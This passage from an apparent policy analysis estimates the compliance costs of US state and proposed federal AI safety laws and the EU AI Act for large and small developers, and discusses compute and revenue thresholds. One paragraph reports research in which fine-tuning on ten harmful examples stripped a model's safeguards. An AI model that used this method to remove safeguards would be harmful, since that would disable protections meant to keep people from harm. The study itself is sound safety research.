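The first table covers California, New York and Illinois from 2028, when the Illinois audit begins. It adds expected fines to the earlier estimates. The low case assumes a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million fine. The high case assumes a 10% chance that all three states impose their maximum fine for a repeated violation, for a total of $7 million.

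Comparing these costs with research spending requires an assumption about Company A's budget. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $70 billion a year at that rate. If Company A has the same expenses and half of them pay for research and development, including computing power, it spends $35 billion a year on research and development. If the share is a quarter, the percentages in the last row double.

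| Enacted state laws, $ million a year | Gross, low | Gross, high | Incremental, low | Incremental, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and audit | 13.63 | 105.94 | 0.12 | 4.80 |
| Reporting | 6.20 | 58.31 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected fines | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Total | 19.85 | 164.95 | 0.20 | 8.50 |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% | 0.24% | 0.0003% | 0.013% |
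| Share of research spending | 0.06% | 0.47% | 0.0006% | 0.024% |

Company A earns $8.5 million in a little over an hour. Both totals are more extreme than the likely result, because each assumes that every cost falls at the same end of its range.

The second table estimates the cost of a hypothetical law that combines the embedded evaluators and emergency shutdowns of California's AB 1 with a required wait before each of A's four yearly releases. The wait is one week in the low case and four weeks in the high case. The state pays the evaluators in the low case, and A pays them in the high case.

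| Stricter law, $ million a year | Gross, low | Gross, high | Incremental, low | Incremental, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, audit and evaluators | 14.13 | 120.94 | 0.62 | 19.80 |
| Reporting | 6.20 | 58.31 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Shutdown readiness and expected loss | 1.73 | 56.34 | 0.35 | 46.34 |
| Delay | 52.00 | 2,340.00 | 52.00 | 2,340.00 |
| Expected fines | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Total | 74.08 | 2,576.29 | 53.05 | 2,409.84 |
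| Share of revenue | 0.11% | 3.8% | 0.08% | 3.5% |
| Share of research spending | 0.21% | 7.4% | 0.15% | 6.9% |

Delay makes up 98% of the low incremental total and 97% of the high one. If all of A's competitors had to wait equally long, the high incremental total would fall to $1.73 billion.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows how the incremental cost of the enacted state laws changes when one assumption is varied at a time, and so where better evidence would help.

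| Change | Low total, $ million | High total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| The hours for regular filings double | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| The audit costs twice as much | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| A would have dropped a tenth of its voluntary safety work without the law | 2.2 | 24.1 |
| One model comes out a week late because of the law | 13.2 | 112.5 |

The official burden hours hardly affect the totals, although industry and government have argued about them more than about any other part of these estimates. The guess about voluntary work affects the totals far more. If A would have let just a tenth of that work lapse without the law, the low total rises elevenfold and the high one nearly triples. A lapse of that size seems quite possible for a company in a hurry, given the reports that OpenAI rushed its testing in 2026. But A could also respond to the law by promising less, and the law would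 then preserve less of the work and cost less.

Releasing a single model late costs more than everything else in the table. Under the stricter law, cutting the wait from four weeks to one would save A about $1.75 billion a year in the high case, if its losses to rivals shrank in proportion. That is more than seven times the combined gross cost of everything else in that law's table. Legislators who want to make a safety law cheaper for large developers should therefore care much more about whether the tests fit into the normal release schedule than about the length of the forms.

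### The Future Society's estimate

The closest published counterpart to these totals is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It was written in December 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal for general-purpose models and the strictest version then under consideration. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to test it with independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system (documented procedures for checking its own compliance).

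The estimate has three parts:

- Internal evaluations. Five extra employees work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000, the highest advertised salary The Future Society found. The work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.
- External evaluations. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, and their firm adds a flat €30,000. The developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them. An evaluation takes one month for most models and three months at 10^26. The chance of failing and having to repeat it rises from 10% at 10^24 to 90% at 10^26.
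- Documentation and quality management. These cost €360,000 for a model of any size, based on figures from the European Commission's own impact assessment.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
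| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of the total | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For GPT-4, which The Future Society estimated took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, compliance would have cost about €1 million against an investment of €457 million, or 0.22%. Compliance is a smaller percentage of the investment for larger models because a hundredfold increase in training compute raises the investment 33-fold but less than doubles the compliance cost.

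These are incremental costs. The Future Society assumed that developers already had red teams and counted only the additional staff. Four models a year at 10^26 would cost €5.7 million, which is within Company A's range of $0.2 million to $8.5 million. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because most of The Future Society's total is for evaluations that the enacted state laws don't require, while Company A's largest added cost is the Illinois audit.

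The investment figure is high for a single model because it includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use for several models. It also includes the other hardware and a year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff. If one model used up a quarter of the hardware's value, compliance would rise to about 0.26% of the total at 10^26 and 1.7% at 10^24, still a small share.

The percentage changes much more if development costs are counted narrowly. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, excluding the cost of a stronger model that helped to train it. Compliance at €0.82 million would be about a seventh of that figure. Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a project spends on computing and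 data, including spending on abandoned versions. They would let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, but acknowledge that it is hard to separate from work that also improves the model.

The most serious omission is delay. Article 28b required compliance before release. At 10^26, The Future Society expected an average of 1.9 external evaluations lasting three months each, or 5.7 months in all. If other release work took one month, the evaluations would delay release by more than four months. At Company A's low-case cost of $13 million a week, a 20-week delay would cost $260 million per model, well over 100 times the €1.4 million in the table. Starting the evaluations during training would shorten the delay. The Future Society's claim that strict rules would not hinder innovation depends on how much the evaluations and training overlap, which it did not estimate.

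The final AI Act replaced Article 28b with separate duties for general-purpose models, and the heaviest duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The 1.34% figure therefore describes models that usually fall below that threshold. The final Act also dropped the requirement for a quality management system for general-purpose models, but added incident reporting.

In 2023 no private developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and The Future Society estimated that doing so would require an investment of about €2 billion. Anthropic's operating expenses in one quarter of 2026 were nearly nine times that. Testing has also become more expensive, because it now includes long agent tasks, cyber ranges and laboratory trials that the 2023 estimate did not cover. Even if compliance now cost ten times as much per model, it would be about 0.7% of the €2 billion investment.

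### Where "17%" and "€400,000" come from

Articles about the EU AI Act often warn that it adds 17% to the cost of developing AI, or that compliance costs €400,000. Both figures derive from a cost model that Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) built for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

They imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, and estimated what each of five proposed duties would cost its developer:

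| Duty | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the €170,000 development cost, assuming the developer was doing none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected the compliance cost in 2025 to be about 36% lower, or roughly 11% of the development cost, after allowing for existing practice and for companies getting better at compliance. They also assumed that only one AI system in ten would be "high-risk" and have to comply.

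"High-risk" is a legal category based on how people use a system. ITIF (2021), a pro-industry US think tank, lists uses in education, hiring, access to financial services, law enforcement and border control. A tool that ranks job applicants would be a typical example.

The €400,000 comes from Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF. He wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to that much for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profits. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It suspected that Mueller had added together two of its figures for a quality management system, the upper estimate of €330,000 to set one up and the €71,400 a year to maintain it, which total €401,400.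 CEPS also complained that the €31 billion estimate seemed to apply the 17% to all spending on AI instead of only the tenth that is high-risk.

CEPS was defending its own work, but it was in the best position to know what its numbers meant. Earlier that month, Mueller had said that his figure accounted for the cost of a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Commission staff said that the EU's impact assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would be "misleading". They disagreed about what companies would do without the law, which also determines most of Company A's incremental cost.

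Later papers have stretched both figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) says that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and that laws in several jurisdictions would increase the percentage. Neither passage mentions that the 17% came from a €170,000 system whose developer started from nothing.

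Neither figure applies to frontier models. The study estimated the cost of duties for high-risk systems, not the later duties for general-purpose models. Most of that cost was staff time, which does not grow in proportion to the cost of training. For a model that cost €100 million, €29,277 would be 0.03%. Applying 17% to Company A's research budget gives $5.95 billion, about 36 times the highest gross estimate for the enacted state laws. If Company A sold a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, the 2021 figures would be of some use, but only for that product.

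### What the totals leave out

Company A's totals do not include the cost of its duties in Europe, which is hard to add because those duties overlap with A's existing work and with other governments' rules. The EU requires model evaluations, for example, but A already runs them. One framework can also serve several governments, as OpenAI's does for California and the EU. The main extra costs are checking where the governments' definitions differ and keeping every version up to date.

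A future federal law could reduce duplication because state laws contain clauses that accept equivalent federal rules. To rely on such a clause, a developer must file a declaration with the state, as Morrison Foerster explains. The savings depend on which duty the clause covers. In the high case, A spends about $100,000 a year filing five incident reports in three states, so filing a single federal set instead would save about $67,000. Replacing the Illinois audit with an equivalent federal audit could save up to $4.8 million.

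Under these clauses, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates state law, so a single mistake could bring both federal and state penalties. The clauses cover only federal rules, so a report to the EU does not replace one to California.

European fines could matter more than all the state fines combined. The maximum EU fine for Company A is about $2 billion, roughly 290 times the $7 million total that the three states could charge for one repeated violation each. Even a 1% yearly chance of the maximum EU fine would add an expected cost of $20 million a year, more than twice A's high incremental total. A careful company's risk is probably much lower, but the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is almost no enforcement record from which to estimate it.

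Written commitments create legal risks beyond the fines in safety laws. A company that sells shares to the public may have to compensate investors if it misleads them about its safety practices. If A had a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million settlement, that would cost an average of $5 million a year. Publishing more can also attract regulators. In its 2026 share prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than they apply to "less transparent competitors".

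A company can also trigger new duties at an awkward time by meeting a definition in its own safety policy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. A week later, the company said it had met the definition. A promise tied to such a definition would be binding in a framework published under California law.

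Management time is missing from most estimates because companies rarely record it. If ten executives who each cost $5 million a year spent 5% of their time on safety law, that would add $2.5 million, nearly a third of A's high incremental total. Renda and colleagues excluded the cost of outside lawyers and consultants because it varies so much from one company to another.

Adding $2.5 million for executives and $5 million for lawsuits would nearly double A's high incremental total, to $16 million. That total would still be about 0.02% of A's revenue.

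### Whether large developers can pay

Anthropic's accounts, the model for Company A's revenue, show a company that could easily afford the enacted duties even in a quarter when it lost money. Rijo gives these figures from the amended prospectus:

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11,555 million | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $16,956 million | $567 million loss |

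Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. A quarter of Company A's high incremental total is about $2.1 million, or 0.4% of that loss. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. This reduction is more than three times Company A's highest gross estimate for a full year under the enacted laws.

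Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even the stricter law's $2.4 billion is less than 2% of that. However, Anthropic needs this money for other spending, as it has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing.

The costs are larger relative to profit. Anthropic's operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. At that margin, Company A would make an operating profit of $10.2 billion a year. The enacted laws would cost it less than 0.1% of that profit, while the stricter law could cost it nearly a quarter.

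Among the other large developers, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for compliance from their other businesses. OpenAI depends more on investors, as it reportedly had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. An extra cost of $8.5 million a year would not change that dependence, but a month without its newest model might make raising money harder.

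### Whether they are willing to wait

Anthropic's warnings about regulation are mostly about speed. Lansing quotes passages in which the company says that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance burden, limit its flexibility, "affect how and when we develop or release new models" or slow its growth. None of those passages includes an estimate of what compliance would cost. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely or large the costs are. Anthropic also warns of "political backlash" over its support for regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

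Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but to slow development further only if the whole industry does. By the estimates for Company A, evaluators cost at most about $15 million a year, while waits could cost more than $2 billion. Anthropic thus seems willing to adopt only the cheaper measure by itself, although its recent six-week training delay is a partial exception.

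Anthropic's legal structure leaves it freer than most companies to choose a slower pace. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors would therefore find it hard to force a faster release, although competitors could still take Anthropic's customers if it slowed down.

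The companies' positions on state laws mostly fit this distinction between paying and waiting. SB 1047, which could have barred a release, divided them:

- Anthropic opposed the bill in July 2024 unless the legislature amended it. Lansing counts the company as an opponent, but that is only half the story. After the August amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".
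- OpenAI opposed it in a letter to Senator Wiener. The company argued that Congress should set the rules, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California.
- Google and Meta also opposed it.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported it.

SB 53 met much less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before it became law. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements, which would have reduced duplicate work. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. When New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and called for a federal law.

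This pattern is only suggestive, because SB 1047 would also have exposed companies to much larger penalties and damages than its successors, and companies had reason to accept a mild state law if they thought it would prevent a stricter one.

The industry's political spending has been far larger than the cost of complying with the state laws. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. That sum would cover the high estimate of Company A's incremental cost for nearly 12 years. The donors have interests in many AI policies, and some invest in much smaller companies, but they were probably worried about more than the cost of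 filing reports.

Anthropic, by contrast, was quietly promoting a federal bill in October 2026, according to a Politico report that Lansing cites. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A power that narrow would rarely delay a release, so supporting it would cost Anthropic little in an ordinary year.

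## Whether smaller developers can absorb the duties

A company with $20 million in revenue could not pay for a large developer's safety program, and no enacted state law requires it to. Companies just above a threshold bear the heaviest relative burden. Start-ups would face a serious burden only if a future law set its threshold by computing power alone.

### One bill for three companies

Writing a framework or hiring an auditor costs a developer roughly the same whatever its revenue, so the table applies Company A's yearly totals under the enacted state laws to all three invented companies.

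| Yearly bill | A ($68 billion revenue) | B ($500 million) | C ($20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million (low incremental) | 0.0003% | 0.04% | 1% |
| $8.5 million (high incremental) | 0.013% | 1.7% | 43% |
| $19.85 million (low gross) | 0.03% | 4% | 99% |
| $164.95 million (high gross) | 0.24% | 33% | 825% |

Any fixed cost takes up a share of C's revenue 3,400 times as large as its share of A's. The gross rows are more relevant to B and C than to A, because a small company is less likely to have a safety program already.

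B would not need to copy A's program, however. It might release one model a year, and if that model is weaker than one already judged safe, B can stop testing early. A lean program for B, at the low-case prices used for A, might look like this:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Tests of one model | $0.58 million |
| One computer-based uplift study | $0.25 million |
| Seven staff for testing, monitoring and filings, at $500,000 | $3.50 million |
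| Model report and regular filings | $0.08 million |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | $0.48 million |
| Total | $4.89 million |

That is about 1% of B's revenue. The number of staff is an assumption, and it decides most of the total.

B owes none of this until its revenue passes $500 million, and then only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A sudden increase in costs gives a company a reason to stay small. At a 15% operating margin, B would need another $33 million in revenue to cover the $4.89 million. A company growing by 50% a year adds that much in about seven weeks, so the cost should deter only a company that has nearly stopped growing.

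If C trained a model above 10^26 operations with investors' money, it would have only the lighter duties, mainly a basic report on each model and reports of critical safety incidents. If the model report cost $50,000 and the legal work took 100 hours at $395 an hour, C would pay about $90,000 a year, or 0.45% of its revenue. The computing power would cost far more.

### What a training run costs, and how fast the price falls

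The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to estimate the cost of training compute. The V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming it rented its chips for $2 an hour each. At that rate, 10^25 operations would cost $17 million and 10^26 would cost $170 million.

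Calculating the cost from chip-hours gives a similar answer. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million.

These prices date from 2024 and 2025. Newer chips should have made computing cheaper since, but a shortage has kept some of it expensive, including what Anthropic buys on short-term contracts. Reasonable round figures for late 2026 are $15 million for 10^25 operations and $150 million for 10^26. They cover only the final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of several leading models.

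Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in its 2024 hardware data that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. If that continues, the prices fall as follows:

| | Late 2026 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | $15 million | $6.8 million | $4 million |
| 10^26 operations | $150 million | $68 million | $40 million |

A run at 10^25 operations would cost C three-quarters of a year's revenue now and a fifth of it in 2031. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller companies each year, even if the law doesn't change. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so a threshold set at the frontier soon falls far below it.

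Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models would exceed fixed training-compute thresholds. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold that would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

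A compute threshold that rises with the frontier would keep most start-ups exempt, but it would also exempt increasingly dangerous models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall over time.

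### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the next day. He granted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

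On 30 November, David Sacks argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than smaller rivals. The proposed threshold is 10^25 operations, roughly a hundredth of the 10^27 or so that leading models now take, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

His arithmetic is right. B's lean program would take about a quarter of C's revenue and add a third to the cost of a $15 million training run. His "eventually" is also fair, given how fast training costs fall.

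But the draft would have this effect only if compute were the sole test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals into legislative language. Those proposals also include a financial test. The *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), covers a developer only if it uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that these thresholds capture few companies.

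Anthropic's defenders rely on the second test. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local lobbying, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". C and nearly all start-ups would fall below it, but a laboratory with no product and several billion dollars from investors could meet it. Sacks's objection mostly fails if the final bill keeps the second test, but he is right about the cost if the bill drops it.

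Cimino did not list the burden on start-ups among the four main criticisms he answered. Most of the pressure came from people who thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or a set standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Such audits would cost a small company less but provide much less assurance. Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the backlash, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

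Hashim also criticizes the draft for giving the Commerce Department no power to set or update standards for evaluators or for safe models. If the department also couldn't update the compute threshold, the problem Sacks worries about would be worse. The June framework avoids this by having a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

### Four ways to draw the line

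The next table shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. It assumes that A has trained a model using 10^27 operations and spends $35 billion a year on research. B and C have each trained a model using 2 × 10^25 operations. B spends $300 million a year on research, and C spends $40 million with investors' help. All of B's revenue comes from AI.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
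| Enacted state laws | Heavier duties | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Heaviest tier | Outside | Outside |
| EU AI Act, for models sold in the EU | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Anthropic's June framework | Inside | Outside, until it earns another dollar | Outside |
| California's AB 1 (bill) | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Lighter duties, including risk assessments |
| 10^25 operations, with no other test | Inside | Inside | Inside |

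LawAI calls compute an excellent first filter, but wants lawmakers to combine it with tiers, exemptions and, where possible, capability tests. The group judges a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists evasion, and is clear and flexible. Compute is a clear measure, but it tracks risk poorly over time.

Revenue measures a company's ability to pay but is a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory that has sold nothing can train a very capable model. Under a threshold based on total revenue, a large private university would also count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model and had no exemption, because it takes in far more than $500 million from tuition, hospitals and grants. Anthropic's wording, "AI-derived revenue", avoids this problem.

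Research spending tracks frontier capability more closely, because the companies that spend the most usually have the strongest models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating companies instead of models, with yearly spending on AI research or computing power as a possible trigger. A company would then know its status for the whole year, and a start-up would not come under the law for building a cheap model. But a company near the threshold can reclassify its spending, as critics of SB 27 have warned.

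The FRONTIER Act combines tests of computing power, revenue and spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, gives the base threshold as 10^26 operations. A "large" developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. C might pass the revenue test, since its sales over three years total $60 million, but the spending threshold is about 17 times that amount.

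Because the bill requires developers to meet both tests, a laboratory could spend $5 billion of investors' money and stay in the lowest tier if it sold nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year, because meeting either test is enough. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text from Lori Trahan's office, also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer close to the line would move nearer to heavier duties by spending more on safety.

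The sponsors seem to have narrowed the most expensive duty, the outside audit, while drafting the bill. The June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defined the audit as a review of "a frontier developer's" compliance and framework. The July bill limits the assessment to a very large developer's framework and practices. A company like B would therefore be exempt even after training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

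A regulator with the power to update the thresholds can correct for drift in either direction. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds can be adjusted by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). But an investor deciding whether to fund a start-up for five years then cannot know which duties it will have in the fourth. Allowing changes only once a year, with a year's notice, would remove much of that uncertainty, though it would also slow the response to a sudden jump in what small models can do.

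### Companies that adapt models, give them away or buy them

Most small AI companies adapt a model that a bigger developer has trained instead of training a large one themselves, and the laws impose few duties on them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, that much compute would cost about $500 million. For an open model trained with 10^25, it would cost $5 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

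The FRONTIER Act is less clear about whether a company that substantially modifies someone else's model has "trained" it. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model that meets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it counts both the original training run and any later "substantial modification" toward that threshold. The answer may depend on how the Commerce Department writes its rules.

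Adapters also benefit from the safety work of the developers whose models they use. If C builds a product on A's model, A has already paid for the tests of biological and cyber capabilities, the red-teaming and the monitoring of accounts. C pays a tiny share of that cost through the price per token. A law that makes A's testing more reliable therefore helps C, which could not check the model on its own and would still lose customers if the model did something terrible.

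A smaller developer that fine-tunes another company's model can rely on only some of the original developer's safety tests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. The smaller developer therefore needs to test again whether the model refuses harmful requests. The original capability tests should still hold, because light fine-tuning probably doesn't teach a model much new biology.

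Dependence on one supplier is a bigger risk for C than any filing. If the government ordered A to withdraw the model behind C's product for 18 days, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, and C had no substitute, C would lose about $1 million, or 5% of its yearly revenue. At a 4% chance each year, the high-case figure used for A, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. Keeping a second supplier ready would remove most of that loss.

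Developers of open-weight models can't monitor how strangers use a downloaded model or repair its safeguards after release. A duty to assess risk before release therefore demands more of them, since they have to test what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The shutdown proposals apply only to copies the developer controls. Revenue thresholds exempt small open-weight developers, because giving a model away earns little. Companies that build on open weights receive the developer's test results but not its ongoing monitoring or safeguard repairs.

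University laboratories are approaching 10^25 operations, though they remain far below 10^26. Apertus, an open model released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, almost two-thirds of the EU's threshold. New York exempts academic research at universities. Without a similar exemption, a rule that used 10^25 operations as its only test would cover the next such project, which would have no budget for compliance staff.

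The enacted laws would barely affect customers. If A passed on its whole $8.5 million cost, a business that spends $1 million a year on A's models would pay $125 more. Under the stricter law described earlier, the same customer would pay about $1,000 more, excluding the cost of delay. A could not just add that cost to its prices, because it is mostly lost sales. Delay would instead affect customers by making them wait longer for a better model.

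### What happened under audit and data protection rules

The closest precedent for the Illinois audit is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law. It requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and larger ones to have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. These figures are for total audit fees, not just the part that section 404 added.

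Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, estimated how Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected small companies. Companies had to comply from 2004 only if outside investors held at least $75 million of their shares, so he compared otherwise similar companies just above and just below that threshold. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also made companies report their earnings more cautiously, which is a benefit, but on balance it lowered the small firms' market value.

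*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies stayed under the $75 million line to remain exempt, by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. B's threshold might encourage the same behavior, though those firms were mostly small and established, and a fast-growing AI company would give up much more by limiting its growth. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit, after the duty had been postponed for years.

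By contrast, most duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, apply to companies of every size. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to the EU. Exposure to the law cut profits by about 8% and sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of profit, while the researchers found no significant effect on the largest technology companies.

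In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors.

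This second result suggests a burden that compliance budgets leave out. The websites dropped small vendors because a well-known name seemed safer. Business customers made nervous by a safety law might choose A over C for the same reason, even if the law imposes no duties on C.

App makers may have suffered more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Other changes to the store may explain some of this, and many of the lost apps had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can say which of those apps would have succeeded.

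The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, while the heavier duties in state AI safety laws cover perhaps eight developers. GDPR studies are therefore good evidence about a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute and no company-size test, but poor evidence about SB 53.

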